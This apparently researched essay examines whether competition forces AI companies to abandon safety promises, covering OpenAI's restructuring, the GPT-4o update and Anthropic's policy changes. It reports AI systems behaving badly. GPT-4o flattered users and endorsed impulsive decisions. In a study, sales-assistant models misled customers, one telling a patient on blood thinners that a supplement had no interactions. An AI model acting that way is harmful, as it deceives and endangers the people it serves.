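A company with enough slack can keep a promise that loses money. Outsiders can seldom see how much slack a company has, but economists have measured a close proxy, which is how much less efficient than its competitors a firm can be and still stay in business. If badly run factories survive for years, a well-run one could spend as much on its principles as the others waste.

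### Weak firms that survive

Economists compare factories by total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined measure of labour, machinery and materials. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. The better plant could therefore waste 48% of its inputs and still produce as much as the weaker one. Typically, 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag remains a year later, so a gap takes between 16 months and three years to halve.

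Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found larger gaps in poorer countries. The ratio of revenue per unit of input between the same two percentiles was 5.0 in India, 4.9 in China and 3.3 in the United States. The Indian and Chinese figures should be compared with 3.3 rather than Syverson's 1.92, because Hsieh and Klenow's method gives a higher American figure. They suspect that government policy explains much of the difference between countries. For example, a firm with political connections may get cheap loans while a more efficient competitor pays high interest and stays small. In China, state-owned plants had 41% lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, as if subsidies were keeping them open. If so, the state gave them room to perform badly and could withdraw it.

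Weak plants may also have less slack than their survival suggests. In a simple model that Syverson uses, entrepreneurs pay to enter an industry before they know how productive they will be, and those who can't cover their costs leave. The survivors can still differ widely in productivity, because even the best plant cannot serve the whole market. Its costs may rise as it expands, or some customers may prefer another product. But the least productive survivor only just breaks even, so an industry can have a wide range of productivity even when its weakest firms have no slack. In real industries too, economists have found that less productive plants are more likely to close in almost every country and period they have studied.

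Some of the measured productivity gap may not exist. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared what American factories originally told the Census Bureau with the cleaned data that economists normally use, and found that the original answers varied far more. By one common measure, industries appeared to divide labour and capital among their plants about five times as efficiently in the cleaned data as in the raw data for 2002 and 2007, and about fifty times as efficiently for 2012. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, likewise warn that differences in measured revenue per unit of input may not reflect real differences between plants. Any exact ratio is therefore doubtful. But measured productivity does predict which plants close, and it would not if the differences were purely measurement error.

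Better evidence of slack comes from industries where competition increased. Syverson describes American iron ore mines, which high transport costs had protected from foreign producers. For decades they produced about two tons of ore per hour of work. Around 1980, Brazilian ore became as cheap in the Great Lakes region as ore from Minnesota. The mines loosened strict rules about which worker could do which task, cut some staff, and by 1985 produced four tons per hour. This suggests they had a lot of slack before 1980, much of it in working arrangements that managers would not have accepted under stronger competition.

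Some owners also act on preferences that cost them money. In a survey of more than 700 medium-sized firms in four countries, which Syverson cites, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found worse management where the founder's eldest son had inherited the top job, and better management where competition was stronger. These are correlations, but they suggest that a family can choose its leader for reasons other than profit and still keep the firm going, and that this is easier when rivals are weak.

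The two findings apply differently to companies that buy AI and companies that develop it. A haulage firm that buys AI may be close to the least productive firm that survives in Syverson's model. A developer with one of the best AI models is more like the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity, but its lead may last months, while a factory's lasts years.

### When customers want the wrong thing

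A firm with slack can behave well at some cost, but competition can also change how much good behaviour costs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. A car owner wants the car to pass, and can go to another garage next time if it fails. Because the state restricted prices, garages could not compete by charging much less, but they could attract customers by illegally passing cars that should have failed.

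Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages also seem to have used leniency to attract business. The researchers did not assign competitors to garages at random, so some other difference between neighbourhoods may explain part of the result. But the lost customers are direct evidence of the mechanism, which is that honest garages lost business.

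This misconduct benefited the customer and harmed everyone who breathed the air. Competition should do the most harm in cases like this. An AI company is in the garage's position when its customers want help with something that hurts other people. A company that sells hospitals a tool for reading scans is in a different position, because hospitals suffer from its errors and would have reason to switch to a more careful supplier.

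Laboratory evidence gives weak support to the same conclusion. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (PNAS, 2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random, and divided 18,123 online participants among them. On average, competition made behaviour worse by a little less than a tenth of a standard deviation. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had competed would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52 or 53 times in 100.

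Results also varied between designs more than chance would explain. The true effect varied by about 1.6 times the typical margin of error of a single experiment, although all the teams were testing the same hypothesis. So a single experiment, however well run, is weak evidence about competition in general. The small average effect also doesn't show that competition between companies is harmless, because participants play for a few minutes and a few dollars, and losing doesn't force them out of a market.

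### Races and sales instructions

The same caution applies to Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, in which pairs of people chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A player who always chose Unsafe and won or tied faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, set by the researchers, of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race.

The winner got 100 points, or each player got 50 after a tie, and a race lasted nine rounds on average. Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn a further point per round, for a total of 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would also tie but earn two points per round, for a total of 68 each, which each would risk losing. At a 90% risk, each would earn 68 × 0.1, or about 7 points, on average.

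| Maximum risk | Expected points, both always Safe | Expected points, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices people actually made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Two reckless players earned no less than two careful players when the risk was lowest, but almost nine tenths less when it was highest. Even at the highest risk, people chose Unsafe more than half the time.

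The rules did make it tempting to choose Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe in one round out of nine would win the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback even in the most dangerous version. This strategy was worth about 99 points. But if both players tried it, they would tie again, and each would have a reason to choose Unsafe in one more round. Two people can therefore drift into a race that neither would have chosen at the start.

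Commercial pressure can also reach an AI model directly, through the instructions of the company that deploys it. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models as sales assistants in 32 situations where the most profitable product was bad for the customer. For each situation, they wrote five versions of the instructions, ranging from one with no commercial aim to one that made revenue the only metric and forbade any caveat that might make a customer hesitate. Another model scored each conversation for harm from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure.

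Under the most extreme instructions, six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of scenarios. In one conversation, xAI's Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The models were no more careful when the potential harm to the customer was greater, and five of them did worse.

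Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, which is a reason to suspect bias. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro score a related set of conversations, and both rated Claude models above the others by about the same margin as Claude did. Human scores on 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude's. Another weakness is that some failures were unrelated to commercial pressure. Even under the mildest instructions, which put customer safety first, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan how to deceive their parents about a trip to Syria.

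The researchers wrote the instructions, so the study doesn't show how often real companies give such orders. It is more informative about the developers, who were selling to many of the same customers at about the same time. Their models' catastrophic failure rates ranged from 0% to 41%, so competition evidently did not force all of them to build a model that would do anything to make a sale. We would need to know whether shops and advertisers avoided the two safest models for being less obedient to tell whether the developers lost sales through this restraint. Some customers may have preferred the safer models, since a shop will probably be sued if its assistant poisons a customer. All eight models are now old, and later versions may behave differently.

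### What experts think

Most experts believe that competition makes AI development less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. The report found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but it found limited evidence of how well these work in the long term.

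*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar opinions from 272 experts, who answered questions in three rounds in late 2025 and saw each other's reasons between rounds. The experts who assessed competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, ranked it among the most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean something much less severe, such as a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

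The experts' estimate fell to about 7% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, so they regarded the pressure as dangerous but not fixed. Nobody can yet check these judgements against outcomes, and many of the experts work on AI risk, which may have made them more inclined to see such risks. Neither publication measures how much revenue a careful company loses, which one would need to know to estimate how much room competition leaves it.

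### Whether directors must maximise profit

The law does not oblige a company to maximise profit, though people often say it does. If it did, replacing a chief executive would make little difference, because any successor would have the same duty. Delaware law matters most here because many large American companies register there, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors of Delaware companies owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but the courts leave them a great deal of discretion.

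Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder cannot win merely by arguing that another decision would have earned more. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder sued because the Chicago Cubs baseball team refused to install lights for night games. Every other major-league team played at night, and the shareholder blamed the Cubs' financial losses on poor attendance. Philip Wrigley, the team's president and majority owner, allegedly considered baseball a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, partly because harm to the neighbourhood might hurt the team in the long run. The Cubs played no night games at home until 1988, seven years after the Wrigley family sold the team.

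*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) shows the limit of this freedom. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, let people post most ads free. Its two controlling shareholders wanted to keep it that way, even after their deaths. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had started a competing site. The two men adopted several measures against eBay, including a plan that would have made it very costly for anyone to build up a large stake. The Delaware court struck the plan down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not adopt a policy that admittedly sought not to maximise its value for shareholders.

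But the court did not order Craigslist to charge for advertisements, and eBay had not asked it to. Together the two cases suggest that directors can give up a lot of profit if they can connect the decision to the company's long-run interest, but that they get into trouble when they say openly that shareholders' interests don't matter. A stricter rule applies when a board sells control of an ordinary company for cash. The board must then seek the best price, even if another buyer would take better care of the mission.

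Executives have a legal reason to describe restraint as good business, whatever their real motive. An AI company that turns down a surveillance contract on moral grounds may tell shareholders that it is protecting its brand. Someone looking for evidence of structural compulsion could take this statement at face value and conclude that the company was only pursuing profit.

### Who can enforce a mission

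Since 2013, Delaware has offered another legal form, the public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. This form removes most of the doubt that *eBay v. Newmark* leaves, because directors no longer have to justify every sacrifice of profit as profitable in the long run.

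The form allows restraint but does little to require it. Directors meet their duty to balance these interests if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. A board that always put growth first could probably meet this standard by arguing that growth serves the mission.

Members of the public cannot sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit, even if the charter names their benefit as the company's purpose. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Now that it is listed, the threshold is $2 million, so a fairly small fund could sue, though it might just as easily complain that the directors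 had given profit too little weight.

Company law therefore does little to make AI companies pursue either profit or their missions. A determined board could legally give up a great deal of money for its mission, but the law would seldom stop a board from neglecting that mission. So it matters more who chooses the directors and whether the company can afford what they decide.

### Revenue, losses and new capital

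Frontier companies differ greatly in what they can afford. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of that year and spent $6.7 billion on research and development alone. OpenAI used $2.5 billion in cash over those six months and had about $17.5 billion left in cash and securities.

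At that pace, OpenAI's money would have lasted three and a half years. But it planned to use $8.5 billion in all of 2025, which meant about $1 billion a month in the second half, enough to use up the money in less than 18 months. The $122 billion it raised in March 2026 would last ten years at $1 billion a month, if all of it arrived in cash. Nobody expected it to last that long, because OpenAI raised it to spend much faster.

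A frontier company's need for capital depends heavily on its own plans. OpenAI could probably have survived for years at its 2025 size. It needed new investors mainly to build larger models and keep up with competitors. This fits the weaker reading of compulsion. The stronger reading would be right if customers soon left a company whose models had stopped improving.

Some promises are also far cheaper to keep than others. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $47 billion, as Anthropic did by one measure in mid-2026, and expects to double it within a year. Turning away customers worth $1 billion a year would cost it about 2% of its present revenue. If it held back its next model and stopped growing for six months, it would end the year with annual revenue of about $66 billion instead of $94 billion, a loss 28 times as large. A company could therefore be free to refuse many particular uses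 of AI and still be under heavy pressure not to slow down.

### What Anthropic's share sale changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 980 million of them at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. These figures imply a total of about 18 billion shares, so the buyers got only about 5% of the company. If each share carries one vote, the sale itself hardly changed who could win a shareholder vote. The balance of votes could shift more once early investors and employees can sell, which they usually can't do until some months after a listing.

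Anthropic also has an unusual safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023 the company described the trust as having five members with no financial stake in Anthropic and a special class of shares that let it choose and remove some of the directors. The trust was expected to choose a majority of the board within four years. Ordinary shareholders could not then replace that majority just for delaying a profitable model. This counts directly against at least the part of the financing argument in which investors dismiss a cautious chief executive.

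One limit on the trust is in its own rules, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. While Anthropic was private, a fairly small group of big investors might have been able to arrange this. Such a majority will be harder to organise once thousands of funds and individuals own the shares, so the listing may eventually make the trust more secure. But investment funds with large blocks of shares could still decide the vote.

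The trustees also cannot make anyone buy shares. Investors who dislike a delay can sell, and anyone can now see the effect on the price the same day. If the price falls, some employees whose pay includes shares may leave for a rival. But Anthropic already has whatever part of the $81 billion went to the company itself, and investors cannot take it back if the company becomes more cautious. For a year or two, Anthropic may need investors' approval less than it did before the sale. If it breaks a costly promise in that time, it will be harder to blame a shortage of capital, though it could still blame the speed of its rivals.

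## What companies did when their stated goals became costly

A company might break a promise because it is short of capital, because it wants to grow faster than the promise allows, or because its leaders prefer to do something else. AI companies have dropped several promises that slowed their growth, and they may never have much wanted to keep some of the others. Promises that a frontier company had to break to survive are harder to find.

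The best-known cases are mostly broken promises, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies keep their word. But we can still learn from them what a company would have lost by keeping its word, and whether a competitor in a similar position behaved differently.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that wanted to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors gave it $137 million in cash. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders later estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donations could provide. In 2019 they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what its investors and employees could earn. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had donated $38 million, had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm but wanted to control it, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the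 stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

Taking on new investors may almost immediately have led OpenAI to give up its Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, asked Altman to protect this promise in a deal with Microsoft, then found a clause that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled to the New Yorker, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman denied at the time that the clause existed and does not remember the exchange. Amodei now runs a competitor, so his account is not neutral, but anyone with the contract could check whether the clause exists.

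After OpenAI's nonprofit board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, investors reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control of the company, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health and education. It said investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

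According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank and its co-investors would pay OpenAI $10 billion in April 2025. They would pay up to $30 billion more if OpenAI changed how it distributed profits by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, but only $10 billion more if it didn't. Keeping its profit cap could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, half of what it hoped to raise. An earlier agreement had given it two years to restructure, according to Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025).

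OpenAI gave up the cap but kept the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) announced this in May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the restructuring. It completed the change in October. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion, and Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's 27% stake at around $135 billion. SoftBank had reportedly paid in full by the end of the year (SiliconANGLE, *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI investment with $22.5B cash infusion*, 2025). Investors put in the money even though the nonprofit stayed in charge, so OpenAI evidently did not have to give up everything it had offered to in December to raise the capital. The two attorneys general had more influence on the result than the company's original promise did.

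Altman explained dropping the cap by saying that it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But if competition keeps profits down, a cap will rarely affect anyone, and investors have no reason to object to it. Investors made $20 billion depend on its removal, so they presumably thought OpenAI's profits might one day exceed the cap.

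The pressure on OpenAI was to grow. It had billions in the bank and would have received $20 billion even with the cap in place, but it would have had to build fewer data centres than it wanted. There is no good comparison with a rival, because Anthropic never had a cap or a nonprofit parent to give up.

Musk's lawsuit has not settled whether OpenAI broke a promise. Musk sued in 2024, asking for $150 billion for charity and an end to the for-profit structure. Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to remain a nonprofit (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer told reporters that he would appeal (Michigan Public,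 2026).

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, acknowledged at the trial that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI needed that much money only if its mission required it to build AGI itself. A nonprofit that studied the risks and published its results could have managed with much less, though it would probably have had less influence over the companies building AGI.

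### A board that could fire its chief executive

Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". The directors could dismiss Altman without any investor's permission, and they did so on 17 November 2023. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and nearly all threatened to leave. OpenAI reinstated Altman within days, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), and McCauley resigned.

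The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published, it found that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. People often describe the episode instead as a victory of profit over safety. The new board had just rehired Altman and had an interest in WilmerHale's finding, but McCauley's testimony partly supports it. She described lies and resistance to oversight, and said that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were rising.

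The directors were therefore not asking OpenAI to give up revenue for safety, so the crisis doesn't show whether it would have. It does show that a legal structure offers little protection when the staff can leave together. If Microsoft had hired everyone, largely the same people would have built similar models at a company not controlled by a nonprofit, and the change of leadership at OpenAI would have moved the work elsewhere without stopping it. This is close to what someone who believes companies are compelled to build AI would predict, except that the pressure came largely from employees, many of whom stood to gain financially from the company's growth.

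OpenAI's directors also handled Altman's dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they gave key stakeholders no advance notice and did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. If they had prepared the staff and explained their reasons, enough employees might have stayed for the company to carry on. Anthropic's trust has a similar legal power over the company's directors, who would face the same difficulty if they dismissed Amodei and the staff wanted to follow him.

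### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

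About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. Its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although the team's use never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was vague, even though it contained a number. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The promise also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and OpenAI kept buying more. If its total had grown fourfold, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25% of the new total. On this very lenient reading, a team with 1% to 2% might have been getting its share. Hardly anyone who read the announcement can have understood it that way, and the people who spoke to Fortune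 clearly didn't.

OpenAI had received a $10 billion investment from Microsoft in 2023, and setting aside even 5% of its chips for the team would not have ruined it. But any chip the team used could not serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model, so the pressure to grow explains the refusals fairly well. Insincerity would explain them too, and OpenAI gave no public explanation that would help us decide. Its competitors had not promised a particular share of their chips, so nobody can say whether they would have kept such a promise, although Leike went on to lead similar work at one of them, Anthropic.

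### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company withdrew the update within days. Two detailed accounts describe how OpenAI came to release it.

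OpenAI trains a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked useful when engineers tested it separately.

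OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tried the best few on a small share of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return the next day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. The rate at which people came back had become an important measure at OpenAI, though when Nick Turley, who later ran ChatGPT, hired a firm to measure usage in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

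A team called Model Behavior also tried HH before release, in what the company called a "vibe check". The team thought HH seemed off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and agreed with users too extravagantly. OpenAI's managers went with the favourable numbers from users over the opinion of their own experts, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more worried about changes in tone. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. Both accounts may be true if nobody mentioned that discussion in the formal review. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

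Competition did not force OpenAI to release HH that week. It had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and neither account mentions a rival's launch that required a response. Waiting a few weeks would have done it little harm. The managers seem to have wanted growth and trusted a measure of it. A structuralist could reply that they had learned to care about that measure because of investors' expectations, and that OpenAI had hired many people from companies that make their money from users' attention. That explanation fits the idea that a market selects managers who feel no pressure, but it makes the April decision look much less like one that any chief executive would have had to make.

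Users quickly noticed HH's flattery and mocked it, so market pressure worked against HH faster than OpenAI's tests had. Market pressure worked less well against a milder version. OpenAI went back to GG, an update from March, because it wanted to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding, although Altman considered GG too sycophantic as well. Many people presumably liked GG. By November 2025 The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis. A study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may have been a symptom of their difficulties. Either way, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT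 was poor evidence that it was doing them good.

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy even if user tests looked good. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and resisted delusional ideas. Outside experts found it safer, though some users complained that it was cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

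That message is better evidence of competitive pressure than a public statement would be, because Turley was not making excuses to outsiders, though managers also invoke competitors to motivate staff. Even so, the goal was growth, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users and was in no danger of disappearing. In the same month, Altman announced that users could choose a friendlier personality and that adults would be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI had banned its customers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after parting ways with the companion app Replika. It gave up much less by doing so then, because it did not yet have a consumer chatbot.

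### Policies that companies changed openly

OpenAI never announced that it was abandoning the 20% pledge. Other companies have changed course publicly and given reasons, as OpenAI itself did on advertising.

In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and said he found the combination of ads and AI unsettling. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said the ads would help it offer AI to people who couldn't pay more, and would not influence the chatbot's answers. This is a weaker case than the others, because Altman had expressed reluctance but had not made a promise. But the company still had alternatives, as its huge funding round in March showed. It wanted to grow by earning revenue from the hundreds of millions of people who paid nothing.

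Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertisements, and bought a Super Bowl commercial to say so. It was under less pressure to sell ads than its rival, because it earned most of its money from businesses and had far fewer free users to support. Refusing ads cost it little and gave it something to advertise. The companies' different choices follow at least as much from how each earns its money as from what their leaders believe, although those leaders also chose how to earn it.

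Google's parent company was profitable enough that Google did not need military contracts to survive, or even to grow quickly. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the US military's Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

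Google's leaders may have changed their minds about what democracies need, or may have wanted the contracts now that fewer employees objected. In neither case did the market compel them. They gave rivalry between states as their reason, so it could still have mattered, but no government had ordered Google to drop the pledge. A year later Anthropic, a much smaller company, refused to give up its own limit on autonomous weapons in a dispute with the Pentagon.

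Anthropic's most important promise, made in its 2023 safety policy, was to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors pushed ahead. The new policy promised regular reports on risk and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

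The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy said that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable safeguards. When Anthropic loosened the policy in February, it cited the general state of the competition and did not name a competitor that had done this, so the change counts as a broken promise.

The pressure on Anthropic was again mainly to grow. It had raised $30 billion that same month, so a pause would not have bankrupted it quickly. But the company might have lost its place at the frontier, and with it much of the influence that its leaders believed justified its existence. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. So both companies, whose leaders disagree about a good deal, ended up with safety promises that depend on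 what others do. This case fits structural compulsion better than the others.

### Restraint that nobody had promised

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model was the best Anthropic had made, and it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected companies and organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. This meant giving up sales to most of the people who would have paid for it.

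No earlier promise clearly required Anthropic to hold the model back, so the decision shows that it had some freedom to limit sales, but not that it keeps its word. How much the decision cost is also uncertain, because selected customers could still use the model, the announcement was excellent publicity for its abilities, and a company short of chips loses less by limiting sales. An attack that used the model could also have been very expensive for Anthropic. Still, a company that had to sell its best model immediately would not have held it back, and Anthropic's business kept growing fast. The argument that a company must deploy a model once it has paid to train it is therefore too strong, at least over a period of months.

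A company that publishes its models' weights could not choose its users in this way. To limit the same danger, it would have to withhold the weights or leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Leaving that material out would probably make the model worse at finding flaws, and others could still train the missing skills back in. Restraint like Anthropic's would therefore hurt a company more if its business depends on giving its models away.

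### Studies of several companies

Two studies compare companies more systematically. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examined Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through company policies, public statements and press reports. Frimpong coded these for each company's ethics structures, the authority those structures held, the strength of competition, whether staff could get a decision delayed, and the outcome. In all four companies, the ethics staff were visible but had limited power over important decisions. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show.

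The idea is plausible, and OpenAI's choice of GPT-4o's numbers over its testers' doubts would be a good example. But the study can't show that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies partly because they had had public controversies over ethics, which would have excluded a company that quietly listened to its ethics staff. One person coded all the evidence, without interviews or internal documents. The main evidence about Google is the departure of two ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT set off the race that is supposed to explain their departure. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet counted it as support for the theory because Microsoft faced the same pressures. To test the theory, the study would have needed to include companies facing weak competition and look for the same pattern there.

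*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* had a fairer sample, since it covered all 16 companies that had signed. It divided their eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

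| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports uses for which they are unsuitable | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
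| Helps citizens understand AI and its limits | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which is also how it sells them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams real resources or authority. This is roughly what one would expect if companies kept the promises that made them money. But some commitments were so vague that it was hard to tell what would count as keeping them, and a few were too easy to keep. For example, many of the fourteen companies that got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound got them because they didn't generate any.

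The comparison between companies fits less well with the claim that they are compelled to pursue profit and power whatever they intend. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. The companies racing hardest to build the best models did better than software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, so strong competition had not led them to abandon every commitment. They also had larger safety staffs, more public attention and more to publish, and the forum had issued guidance on meeting such commitments. Each company received only one score, so the study can't show whether any of them did less once a rival pulled ahead.

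## The slowdown of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several frontier companies said that AI was advancing too fast, and two of the companies held back some of their own work. If competition determines the pace of development, companies should be able to hold back work only when they lose very little by it or when their rivals slow down too.

### From July to September

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to control it. They said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

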